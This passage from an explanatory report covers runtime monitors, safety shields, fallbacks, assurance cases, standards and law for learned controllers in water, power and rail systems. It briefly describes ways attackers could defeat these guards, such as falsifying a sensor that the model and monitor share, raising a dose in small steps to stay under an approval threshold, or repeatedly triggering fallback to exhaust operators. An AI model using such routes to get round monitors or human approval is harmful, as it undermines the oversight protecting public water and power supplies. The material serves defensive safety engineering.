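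The decision module has to switch while the backup can still rescue the situation. To find that point, Damare and colleagues use a barrier certificate, a function $h(x)$ of the grid's state $x$. It is negative in every unsafe state, and its mathematical properties guarantee that if the backup takes over while $h$ is positive, $h$ never becomes negative. Before each action $u$ of the neural network, the module predicts the value of $h$ one step ahead, $\hat{h}(x,u)$, and subtracts the largest possible prediction error, $\lambda(u)$. It switches to the backup if

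$$\hat{h}(x,u) - \lambda(u) \le 0$$

For example, if the error is at most 0.02, the neural network stays in control when the predicted value is 0.05, but the backup takes over when it is 0.01. The module also switches to the backup if the state could cross its operating limits within one step.

Damare and colleagues tested whether the module switched too early by replacing the neural network with a controller that kept raising the voltage. Over 100 runs, the module switched after 127.4 steps on average, and the voltage would have become unsafe after 130.2, about nine milliseconds later. An early switch would have reduced performance somewhat, because the backup took between 42% and 52% longer than the neural network to bring the voltage to its target and then strayed about four times as far from it. The module never switched in 100 ordinary runs of each of three versions of the microgrid,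 so the protection did not reduce performance in normal use.

Damare and colleagues also searched for small input changes that would make the network propose an unsafe action. They found such changes in at most 0.008% of attempts, and the module switched in time to keep the voltage safe. But the proof assumes that the module has the true state $x$. If an attacker falsifies a voltage reading that the network and the module share, the module will calculate safety for the wrong state.

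The design also needs a mathematical model of the plant and a proof that the backup is safe. Both were feasible for three power sources, but would be much harder for a national grid or the chemistry of a river. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes the need to prove the backup safe beforehand by checking commands during operation. In one case study, neural network controllers provably prevented collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft even though the controllers occasionally produced unsafe commands.

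Shielding is a related technique that overrides a controller's unsafe commands. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) notes that an earlier shield relied on barrier functions that nobody had formally verified, so it had no guarantee of correctness. A utility that buys a shield should ask who verified the function it relies on.

### Monitors and common-cause failures

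A runtime monitor tests a model's outputs during operation and blocks those that fail. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), the monitor's purpose is to limit how much of a system people have to trust highly. Engineers may be able to verify a short program that checks a large neural network's outputs, even though they can't verify the network itself.

*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) proposes measuring the safety a monitor adds, the hazard that remains and the availability lost. All three measures are necessary because a monitor that rejected every output would let no errors through but would make the component useless. Suppose a model errs once in 1,000 demands, and its monitor misses 1% of those errors and wrongly rejects 2% of correct outputs. In 100,000 demands, the monitor would catch 99 of the 100 errors and miss one. It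 would also reject 1,998 correct outputs, about 20 for every error it caught.

One error in 100,000 is a good result, but it assumes that the monitor is just as likely to catch one error as another. Suppose 10% of the model's errors come from a false sensor reading that the monitor also uses, so that the monitor misses all of them. If $p$ is the model's error rate, $m$ the share of other errors that the monitor misses and $\beta$ the share of errors with a common cause, the combined rate is

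$$p\,\big[\beta + (1-\beta)\,m\big] = 0.001 \times (0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.01) \approx 0.00011$$

This rate is about 1.1 in 10,000, eleven times as high as before. A monitor that caught all errors except the common-cause ones would only reduce it to 1 in 10,000. If a second sensor cut the share of common-cause errors from 10% to 1%, the rate would fall to about 2 in 100,000 with the original monitor. A utility in this position should buy the sensor before trying to improve the monitor.

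These are probabilities of accidental errors. An attacker who controls the shared sensor can defeat both the model and the monitor at any time, so the monitor adds no step to that path in the cost formula for attacks.

Giving two systems separate sensors doesn't guarantee that they fail independently, because some situations are hard for any system to interpret. Bloomfield and Rushby call it naive to multiply two failure rates of 1 in 10,000 and claim 1 in 100 million, since no feasible test can show that the failures are independent. A second model may still help, but nobody can say by how much.

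### Checking train signs by their geometry

Two studies from Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf show the benefits and drawbacks of using a monitor for railway perception. *Certified Control for Train Sign Classification* (Roßbach and Leuschel, 2023) examines three signs from German shunting yards, where locomotives move wagons at low speed. One sign tells the train to stop and the other two let it pass. All three show two semicircles and differ only in the angle of the semicircles, so a classifier can mistake a stop sign for one of the others and send a train past it.

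Under certified control, the learned component must supply evidence for its answer. When it detects a sign, it passes the monitor a certificate containing the image and the sign's type and position. The monitor cuts out the sign and uses conventional image processing to look for two separate shapes of similar size and orientation. It then compares their angle with the one expected for that sign, which is 0 degrees for stop signs and 45 or 90 degrees for the others. If no pair of shapes fits, the monitor rejects the detection.

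Because public datasets did not include these signs, Roßbach and Leuschel pasted altered copies of a few sign images onto pictures from train journeys. This gave them 28,283 test images with 43,638 signs. They tried three sizes of the same detection model:

| Model | False detections, no monitor | False detections, with monitor | Correct detections, no monitor | Correct detections, with monitor | Correct detections lost |
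|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | 4,597 (15.3% of all detections) | 2 (0.01%) | 25,514 | 21,714 | 14.9% |
| Small | 3,545 (11.7%) | 3 (0.01%) | 26,790 | 22,831 | 14.8% |
| Medium | 5,944 (20.7%) | 0 | 22,728 | 20,460 | 10.0% |

The monitor removed almost every false detection and took only 0.7 milliseconds per check, but it cannot add a sign that the model missed. A train may therefore keep going past a missed stop sign. Without the monitor, the models missed between 39% and 48% of the signs. The monitor raised this to between 48% and 53% by wrongly rejecting some correct detections.

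The near-perfect error rates may also be partly due to the test images, in which all the signs came from a few originals. Real signs can be dirty, bent or partly hidden. Roßbach and Leuschel call for field tests, and they had not yet verified the monitor program.

Certified control deliberately omits independent perception, so the monitor and the model use the same image. The monitor should block many attacks that make the model detect a sign in a meaningless pattern, because the pattern lacks the right shapes. It would accept a well-made fake sign, and could do nothing about a sign that someone had covered up.

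### Adding a map of the signals

In the second study, *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control*, Gruteser, Roßbach and colleagues (2024) combined the sign monitor with a map. They built a formal model of a shunting yard. The model describes the trains, points and signals in precise logic so that software can check whether the steering rules are safe. They had already verified the steering system on the assumption that perception works perfectly, but in this study they used a real image detector.

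At each simulated step, the program picked a photograph that matched the train's position and the current signal, and passed it to the detector. There was then a 75% chance that the train moved; otherwise, something in the yard changed, such as a signal. A run ended when a dangerous situation arose or the train could go no further.

The safety shield used the map to locate signals. It ignored detections anywhere else and stopped the train if the detector found no signal at a mapped location. Gruteser and colleagues ran 500 simulations of each combination of shield and monitor. In one version, they exempted stop signals from the monitor so that the monitor could not wrongly reject them.

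| Shield | Sign monitor | Runs without danger | Distance travelled (units) | False detections | Correct detections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 100% | 6.4 | 500 | None |
| No | All except stop signals | 100% | 6.1 | 500 | None |
| No | All signals | 63.2% | 221.2 | 0 | 2,335 |
| Yes | No | 82.8% | 247.8 | 20,611 | 9,155 |
| Yes | All except stop signals | 80.4% | 247.0 | 20,993 | 8,929 |
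| Yes | All signals | 63.0% | 216.8 | 0 | 2,094 |

The two perfect safety scores aren't useful evidence of safety, because the train hardly moved. The detector soon reported a stop signal that wasn't there and the train stopped, which shows how false detections reduce availability.

The shield alone gave the best useful result. When Gruteser and colleagues added the full monitor, false detections fell from 20,611 to none, but correct detections fell by 77% and more runs became dangerous. They traced the cause in the simulation records. The detector would correctly identify a signal that let the train pass, and the signal would then change to stop. The detector would also detect the change, but the monitor would wrongly reject that detection. Because a signal had already been detected there, the shield no longer intervened, and the train ran past the stop signal.

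With stop signals exempt, the monitor no longer caused this harm. The remaining difference of 2.4 percentage points from the shield alone is small enough to be chance. But this monitor also had no measurable benefit. The shield was already ignoring false detections away from known signals.

Both studies tested prototypes, and an accident risk in 17% of runs is far too high for a railway. The second study is still good evidence that engineers have to test guards together, because two measures that each remove errors can make the system less safe when combined. It also suggests that a monitor can safely reject a doubtful signal to proceed, but that the train should obey a doubtful signal to stop.

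The map helps because it doesn't depend on the camera. An attacker who covers up a signal would make the train stop at the signal's mapped position instead of sending it through. The railway has to keep the map accurate and protect it from tampering, and a map of signals doesn't help detect a person on the track.

### One-way data flow

CISA and its partners recommend one-way transfers and intermediate storage that the utility audits when plant data has to reach business networks. The strictest version is a data diode, a link with a transmitter on the plant side and only a receiver on the business side. An attacker who takes over a vibration-monitoring model in the office network cannot use that link to send commands to the pumps.

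The protection disappears if the vendor also has a remote maintenance connection to the same control network, so the utility has to look for every route back into that network. The measure also doesn't stop false sensor data from going out, or an operator from acting on the bad advice that results.

The main drawback is that K-water's automatic dosing, or any other model that acts, would have to run inside the control network. It could still send its data out one way to engineers who retrain the models, but the new model files would have to come back in by another route, and each file could give an attacker a way in.

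### Human approval and fallback

If an operator has to approve every action, a wrong output cannot do harm until a person accepts it. A model that recalculates every one to five minutes, like K-water's, would need 288 to 1,440 approvals a day. *Planning for Mistakes* warns that people who see too many prompts click them away, which is consistent with experiments on operators' attention.

A utility could require human approval only for large changes, such as a dose that rises by more than 20% at once. An attacker could then use smaller steps, since five increases of 15% double the dose. A better rule would measure the change from the last dose a person approved. CISA and its partners suggest adding human intervention where a safety threshold, a different sensor or a change of state warrants it. They also warn that with AI in direct control, a problem can escalate before operators notice it.

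To judge an unusual dose, the operator needs evidence that the model didn't use, such as a new water sample. CISA and its partners also suggest using human senses and separate temperature or vibration sensors.

A fallback lets a utility keep operating when it no longer trusts the model. CISA and its partners recommend that utilities set thresholds in advance for returning to non-AI systems, and include steps for bypassing or replacing the model in their emergency procedures. The fallback can be partial. In an example from *Planning for Mistakes*, when a driverless train's laser scanner fails, the train continues on cameras alone, but runs more slowly and keeps a greater distance from obstacles.

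Returning to conventional control doesn't help against a false reading if the old controller uses the same meter. It also works only if the utility has maintained the old controller and its staff have practised without the model, which costs money every year for equipment that may never run. If the plants that use K-water's system shared a flaw, as many as 43 might need conventional or manual dosing at the same time, and the Hwaseong plant has teams of only four.

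An attacker can also trigger the fallback. Someone who knows that three odd readings switch the plant to manual control can keep causing them until the operators are exhausted or turn the check off.

### More code, and tasks without a simple test

Every guard is also a new part that can fail. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that both checking and intervening add complexity and can introduce new hazards. A monitor has software, settings and perhaps an update channel, all of which enlarge the attack surface. An attacker who takes over the dosing monitor could reject every dose and stop water treatment.

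The objection is weaker for small guards than for large ones. The sign monitor tests a few geometric conditions, while the models it checks have between 3 and 26 million parameters, so engineers can inspect the monitor far more thoroughly. An attacker can also do less with a guard that can only stop the process than with a controller that can do anything. This limit helps little in a power grid, which has no safe way to stop, so a guard there should hand over to another controller instead.

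A more serious difficulty is that some tasks have no simple test. Engineers can describe a shunting sign as two semicircles at a certain angle, but the National Academies report raises the question of how anyone would specify that an image contains a car. A pram on the track poses the same problem. If engineers could write a reliable rule for recognising one, the railway wouldn't need a learned detector.

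A railway could instead check whether the image is familiar and slow the train when it isn't. The National Academies call this novelty detection and say it will never be perfect. Neural networks learn only the features they need for their training task, so they can fail to recognize an object as new if it differs in a feature they never had to learn. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) still describes monitors as a promising way to make learned perception safer, but a monitor that is itself learned also needs a safeguard.

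Bloomfield and Rushby suggest changing the task until a simple guard is enough. Their example is an autonomous shuttle bus that runs on its own track and so wouldn't need sophisticated perception. Driverless metros already work this way, but fencing a whole national network would be very expensive.

A conventional sensor could also trigger the brakes for anything solid ahead. Bloomfield and Rushby propose several such guards, each for particular conditions, with a simple and well-tested detector choosing between them. For a train, the obvious condition is speed. At the braking rate used earlier, a train travelling at 25 km/h stops in about 34 metres, which a radar or laser scanner could plausibly cover. At 120 km/h it needs about 790 metres. A railway could therefore guard a slow driverless train in a shunting yard without relying on AI, but on a fast open line it would still have to trust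 the learned detector.

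## Assurance cases, standards and law

If a railway can't guard a fast train with a simple mechanism, it has to decide whether it trusts the learned detector enough to run the service. Engineers usually set out their reasons for such a decision in an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe or secure for a stated use. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, 2024) takes its definition from an international standard that also requires the case to state its assumptions. An auditor can then challenge those assumptions, which often matter more than the test results when a component is learned.

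### A claim about a dosing adviser

Suppose the invented treatment plant installs a learned adviser that recommends a coagulant dose once a day. A meter at the outlet measures the turbidity of the filtered water and stops the supply if it is too high. One fragment of the plant's assurance case might look like this:

| Part of the case | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | Bad advice lets badly treated water leave the plant less than once in 100 years |
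| Argument | This takes both a seriously low recommendation and a failure of the outlet meter |
| Evidence about the adviser | On 3,000 past days, laboratory tests found no recommendation that was seriously low |
| Evidence about the meter | In regular tests, it failed to stop the supply at most once in 100 times |
| Assumption | Readings are either true or wrong by chance |

The case gives the operator no credit for catching errors, in case he accepts every recommendation. If the adviser made a serious error on one day in 1,000, the probability of 3,000 days without one would be

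$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{1000}\right)^{3000} \approx 0.05$$

so the utility can be 95% confident that the true rate is lower than that. Multiplying by the meter's failure rate gives one day in 100,000, or about once in 270 years, which is well within the claim.

If someone falsifies the river's turbidity reading, the tests on past days are no evidence of what the adviser will recommend, because they used true readings. An attacker can also choose the day, and would presumably choose one with a storm. If the outlet meter uses the same network, the attacker can falsify its reading too, and then neither of the two failure rates applies. Engineers call this kind of doubt a defeater, meaning that the claim no longer follows from the evidence even though the evidence is still true.

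Another 3,000 days of tests wouldn't remove this doubt. Wiring the outlet meter directly to the valve would help more, because the attacker would then need to reach the meter itself. He could still keep trying, and if the meter failed independently on one day in 100, he would have an even chance of success within 69 days, unless the repeated supply interruptions led someone to look for the cause.

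### Random faults and chosen inputs

The safety standard IEC 61508 uses safety integrity levels (SILs) to grade systems by how likely they are to fail. A mechanism that acts only when needed must fail fewer than 1 in 10 times for SIL 1, and fewer than 1 in 10,000 times for SIL 4. IEC 62443, a series of standards for the security of industrial control systems, has four security levels based on the threat a system must withstand. Level 1 covers casual or accidental misuse, and level 4 covers deliberate attacks by skilled people with extensive resources. A relay can therefore reach a high SIL and still be easy to disable on purpose.

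Probabilities alone are not enough to assess a learned component that someone may attack. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report by the British consultancy Adelard for the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation, explains that a fixed model's failures are in principle systematic, meaning that the same input produces the same error. Because nobody can list all the inputs that cause errors, Adelard considers it more practical to treat the failures as random. This works reasonably well for accidents, but an attacker who finds an input that causes a serious error can use it every time.

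Security-informed safety means examining safety claims with attackers in mind. For each assumption in the safety case, engineers ask who could make it false and what that would take. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 calls for an analysis of security threats if the hazard analysis finds malicious action reasonably foreseeable. After the attacks of 2026, an American water utility could hardly argue that malicious action is not reasonably foreseeable.

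Neither standard was designed for learned components. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 advises against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, begins to fill the gap. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect equipment controlled by AI (such as an acidity relay behind a dosing model), and the use of AI to design safety functions. According to Adelard, TR 5469 aims to be consistent with IEC 61508 in its terminology and focus on whole systems. But as a technical report, it offers information and methods rather than requirements that a vendor could claim to meet.

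The requirements are to follow in a separate series, ISO/IEC TS 22440, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. Part 1 is to contain the requirements and Part 2 is to give guidance on them. The standards bodies registered Part 1 as a new project in May 2024. The comment period for a committee draft of Part 3, a collection of examples, closed on 11 April 2026. The scope published by BSI, the British standards body, includes "general considerations" on how security threats can affect the safety of an AI system. This is a step towards security-informed safety, but a utility will need more specific guidance to decide which attacks to test.

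### The track detector of a driverless regional train

The German research project safe.trAIn aims to build a sound safety case for a driverless regional train on open track. Schnitzer and colleagues, several of whom work at Siemens, propose a method for the part of such a case that deals with AI.

The method starts from a list of AI safety concerns, problems specific to AI that could make a system unsafe. Specialists in AI, safety and railways choose the relevant concerns and break each into narrower goals. They then derive verifiable requirements from each goal, and each requirement must be either met or not met. Engineers measure the component, correct what fails and measure again until it meets every requirement.

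Schnitzer and colleagues apply this to a track detector, which decides for each pixel of a camera image whether it shows track. They score it by intersection over union, the area that both the model and the correct answer mark as track, divided by the area that either marks. If the track covers 1,000 pixels and the model marks 1,000, of which 900 are correct, the score is 900/1,100, or 0.82. These are some of the requirements, in simplified form:

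| Safety concern | Goal | Verifiable requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate labels | A reliable labelling process | The people who label images pass a test on the guidelines |
| Inaccurate labels | A known effect of wrong labels | Training on deliberately spoiled labels changes the score by no more than a set amount |
| Synthetic images | The model treats real and synthetic images alike | Activity inside the network differs by no more than a set amount |
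| Lack of robustness | The model copes with dust, bad weather and poor light | The score stays above a threshold in each condition |
| Lack of robustness | Resistance to attacks is irrelevant here | Experts approve a written argument for this |

Without labelling guidelines, one person may mark only the metal rails and another the whole track, and a model trained on both sets of labels would learn an inconsistent definition of track. An auditor can't check much from the statement "the training data are accurate" alone, but can ask to see the guidelines and the test results.

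For robustness, the requirement is

$$PI(D_i) \ge v_i \quad \text{for every } i$$

where $D_i$ is a set of images showing condition $i$, $PI$ is the model's score on them and $v_i$ is the threshold for that condition. Schnitzer and colleagues leave the thresholds to the project's experts and report no test results, so their example explains how to organise evidence without establishing that the detector is safe. They also acknowledge that meeting the requirements gives no estimate of the probability of harm, and that something can get lost when people split a concern into parts. A detector might pass separate tests in rain and in poor light, for example, but fail in rain at dusk.

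The last row of the table connects the method to the weakest-link argument. Schnitzer and colleagues exclude attacks on the detector's images because the project's risk analysis rated their likelihood as "negligibly small". They add, citing a 2017 paper, that even academics question the benefit of testing and hardening models against such attacks.

This argument has some merit on open track, where using a real obstacle is simpler than deceiving a camera, but not for tampering with lenses in a depot. The likelihood of an attack also depends on what attackers want and which easier attacks remain possible, so it can change even if the railway doesn't. The experts who approve the exclusion are required to know about safety, AI and the application, but not security. Adding a security specialist would be a cheap improvement.

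### Lessons from aircraft and nuclear power

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, identify three ways for assurance to fail. It can address the wrong risks, use techniques that are too weak for the right ones, or fail to communicate its claims to the public and others affected. They compare current practice for AI with the way engineers develop critical systems such as flight controls:

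1. Describe the environment, including people and other equipment.
2. State what the system has to achieve there.
3. Look for hazards.
4. Set safety requirements.
5. Check that these requirements deal with all the hazards.
6. Specify how the system will work.
7. Build it and verify that it meets the requirements.
8. Make the overall assurance case.

According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no accident of a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure of verification, although engineers rely mainly on code reviews, static analysis (automated checks of the code) and testing. They trace the failures to step 5, as in the fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, where the developers had not dealt with the likelihood and hazards of a fault in a single sensor. A dosing model that depends on one turbidity meter could fail in the same way even if its software did exactly what the vendor specified.

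Verification is also a problem for learned components. Engineers verify conventional software largely by understanding how it works in every circumstance, which they can rarely do for learned behaviour. A utility that buys a learned controller therefore has to worry about verification, where aircraft makers have succeeded, as well as the step where they have failed.

Bloomfield and Rushby direct much of their criticism at safety frameworks for general-purpose AI, whose developers often don't know where customers will use it. A water utility is better placed because it knows its river, its pumps and the people who drink the water, which is also a reason not to leave the assurance case to the vendor. The US aviation regulator certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, but never software by itself, because the software's hazards depend on the aircraft. Likewise, a general certificate for a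 dosing model would have limited use at a particular plant.

Adelard is more pessimistic about the components themselves. It considers that, with current technology, AI components cannot feasibly match the reliability of conventional software except in the simplest applications. Adelard's report is not entirely independent of Bloomfield and Rushby's paper, because Bloomfield also co-wrote an earlier Adelard study for the same regulator.

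British nuclear operators normally justify a computer-based safety system by showing that its developers followed good practice throughout and by having the finished product independently assessed. Both are difficult for AI. Good practice in AI changes quickly, and following it does less to prevent errors when a system's behaviour is determined by data rather than a written design. Independent testers usually look for mistakes near boundaries, such as the highest permitted pressure, and assume the software behaves predictably in between, but a learned model may have errors far from any boundary they would think of testing. Adelard also advises against relying on a model's own measure of its confidence, because there is little evidence that it matches the probability of being right.

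This argument is strongest for models with huge numbers of possible inputs, such as camera systems. A small dosing model is easier to examine. If it uses four readings and engineers divide each into 100 steps, there are 100 million combinations. A computer that checks 10,000 a second can check them all in under three hours. Nobody knows the right dose for every combination, but the computer can list all those where the model departs by more than 20% from the simple dosing formula. That list would include the muddy, warm water for which the invented model underdoses. The check wouldn't reveal false readings, and a model that also uses the past day's readings would have far too many combinations to check.

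Adelard doesn't conclude that nuclear sites should do without AI. British operators must reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable, so a less reliable component can be justified if it removes more risk than it adds and the remaining risk is tolerable. The same could apply in water treatment, where K-water's manual dosing took more than half an hour to respond to a sudden change. Adelard recommends that assurance methods start with systems that have limited control or none, then move on to fully autonomous ones. It also warns against putting a person "in the loop" mainly to take the blame, when that person may be unable to recognise the model's errors.

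### The four principles of the joint guidance

The guidance that CISA and its partners published in December 2025 is the most direct advice on AI in operational technology. It has four principles:

| Principle | Main tasks for the utility | Example for a dosing model |
|---|---|---|
| Understand AI | Settle who is responsible at each stage of the system's life, and train staff to question its outputs | Operators practise checking doses against water samples |
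| Consider AI use in the OT domain | Find out whether established technology would do, keep control of plant data, and agree terms with the vendor | The contract lets the utility turn the AI features off |
| Establish AI governance and assurance frameworks | Assign roles from the chief executive down, include AI in security audits, and test away from the live process first | The model controls a simulated plant, then real controllers in a test rig |
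| Embed oversight and failsafe practices | List AI components and everything that relies on them, log their inputs and outputs, and plan for their failure | The log distinguishes the model's changes from the operator's |

Under the second principle, a utility should compare the model with simpler technology before buying it. In the invented plant, that could be the dosing formula. If the formula reduces chemical use almost as much, the utility can avoid the training data, the update channel and much of the assurance work.

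The guidance illustrates this principle with a fictional organisation considering AI to predict generator failures. The system should give 30 days' warning, and the targets include 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs. False alarms should be "rare", but the example gives no figure. The only risk listed is that staff might replace equipment too early. A missed failure could be more dangerous, and an attacker would have more reason to cause one. Even a model answer can evidently address the wrong risks, which is Bloomfield and Rushby's first type of failure.

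CISA and its partners say that following their advice is voluntary and doesn't change any legal duty. They find that current international technical standards for AI are broadly aligned with office IT rather than OT, and that AI systems may not meet the strict safety standards of critical infrastructure. They refer readers to documents on securing AI from the European standards body ETSI, but tell them to judge whether these suit their plants. For managing AI risk more generally, they point to a framework from NIST that isn't specific to OT.

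They also recommend exploring tools that explain a model's decisions, but call it an open question whether the tools would be adequate for OT. Regulators may require an audit trail that an opaque model can't readily provide.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is binding law, but it treats the three sectors differently. As adopted in 2024, it classes AI systems as high-risk if they are intended as safety components in the management and operation of water or electricity supply. The preamble describes safety components as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people's health and safety but aren't necessary for the infrastructure to function. It gives systems for monitoring water pressure as an example and excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity.

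Some learned components are hard to place on either side of this line. A model that detects dangerous pressure would probably be high-risk, while a detector intended only to find intruders would not, even though misleading either could help an attacker. A dosing controller is harder to classify. It fits the Act's definition of a safety component, which includes parts whose failure endangers health, but it doesn't fit the description in the preamble, because the plant needs some form of dosing to function. A load forecast that only helps operators plan is less likely to qualify.

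High-risk systems must meet requirements on risk management, data, records, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The requirements explicitly include, where appropriate, measures against poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model fail. Providers of systems for water and electricity assess their own compliance, without an outside body.

Most of the Act doesn't apply directly to AI safety components covered by EU rail interoperability legislation, which already governs trains and signalling. Instead, the European Commission has to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it adopts new rail rules. Schnitzer and colleagues cite the draft Act's robustness requirement in support of their method but leave out attacks, which the same article of the Act addresses. Future rail rules could make that omission harder to defend.

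None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The earlier date applies to uses that the Act itself lists, including water and electricity supply, and the later one to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. For rail, the timing depends mainly on when the Commission revises the sector's own rules.

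### Plants that cannot stop for testing

Standards, guidance and law all call for testing of some kind, but a waterworks or a grid can't shut down for a month for it. Thapa and colleagues see a general mismatch between research and practice. Infrastructure operators depend on black boxes, have old equipment, can rarely take systems offline and can tolerate few false alarms. Researchers often design their experiments without these constraints, which affect small predictive models as well as frontier AI.

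Thapa and colleagues derive five criteria for judging whether a safeguard would be useful under such conditions. The table applies them to the instruments described here:

| Criterion | Where a utility finds most help | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Time from detection to containment | Joint guidance on fixed thresholds for returning to conventional control | A time limit for the whole response |
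| Explanations that support decisions | Joint guidance on interpretable models and logging | Evidence that operators decide better with the explanations |
| Resistance to attack | IEC 62443's attacker levels; the EU AI Act's requirements | Tests of combined attacks that don't disturb the supply |
| Supply-chain security | Joint guidance on vendor disclosure and lists of software components | Evidence that a component of known origin behaves safely in this plant |
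| Incident response | Joint guidance on plans for bypassing the model | Regular practice without the model while the plant keeps running |

The first criterion corrects the common practice of reporting only how quickly a detector raises an alarm. Suppose a detector raises an alarm within one minute, the operator takes eight minutes to confirm it and ten to get approval, and switching to conventional control takes another six. The full 25-minute response is usually fast enough for coagulant dosing, but in the grid competition's simulator an overloaded line would already have disconnected. A study that reported only the one-minute detection time would make the detector look equally good for both uses.

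Good procedures could shorten this response even with the same detector, for instance by letting the operator switch to conventional control without approval. Thapa and colleagues observe that frameworks often stop at principles such as "human oversight" and don't specify how staff should escalate a decision or roll back a model. Responsibility can also be unclear. If a vendor's update starts to recommend odd doses at night, the contract has to specify whether the utility may restore the old version on its own.

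A plant that can't stop can still run a new model in shadow mode, in which the model receives live data but nobody uses its output. This tests the model on the plant's own water without disturbing operations. CISA and its partners recommend testing in simulations and on separate equipment before production, and shadow mode fits between those tests and real control. But shadow mode doesn't show what would happen if the plant followed the model's advice.

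Rare conditions also take a long time to cover. If summer storms affect one day in 500, the 3,000 days in the dosing adviser's assurance case contain only about six of them. With no serious error in six storms, the utility can't rule out, at the same 95% confidence, an error rate of up to 39% in such storms. The overall figure of less than one in 1,000 could be correct even if the error rate in storms were that high. To get the same assurance for storms as for ordinary days, the utility would need about 4,000 years of records, so it has to rely on simulated storms or laboratory tests with muddy, warm water.

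Attacks are even harder to test on a live plant. Thapa and colleagues want evidence about combined attacks, such as poisoned training data together with physical manipulation, because a system that resists each attack separately may not resist both at once. A utility can feed false readings to a copy of the model without risk. To find out whether the operators would notice, it would have to run an exercise on a training simulator or show false values to the people running the real plant.

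Adelard expects almost any change to a model or its training data to require complete revalidation, since even the order of the training data can alter the result. A plant that retrains its dosing model every month would have to repeat the tests each time. It could retrain less often and accept some drift, or keep the old model in control while the new one runs in shadow mode. Either way, the assurance case has to cover the procedure for changing models as well as the model in use.
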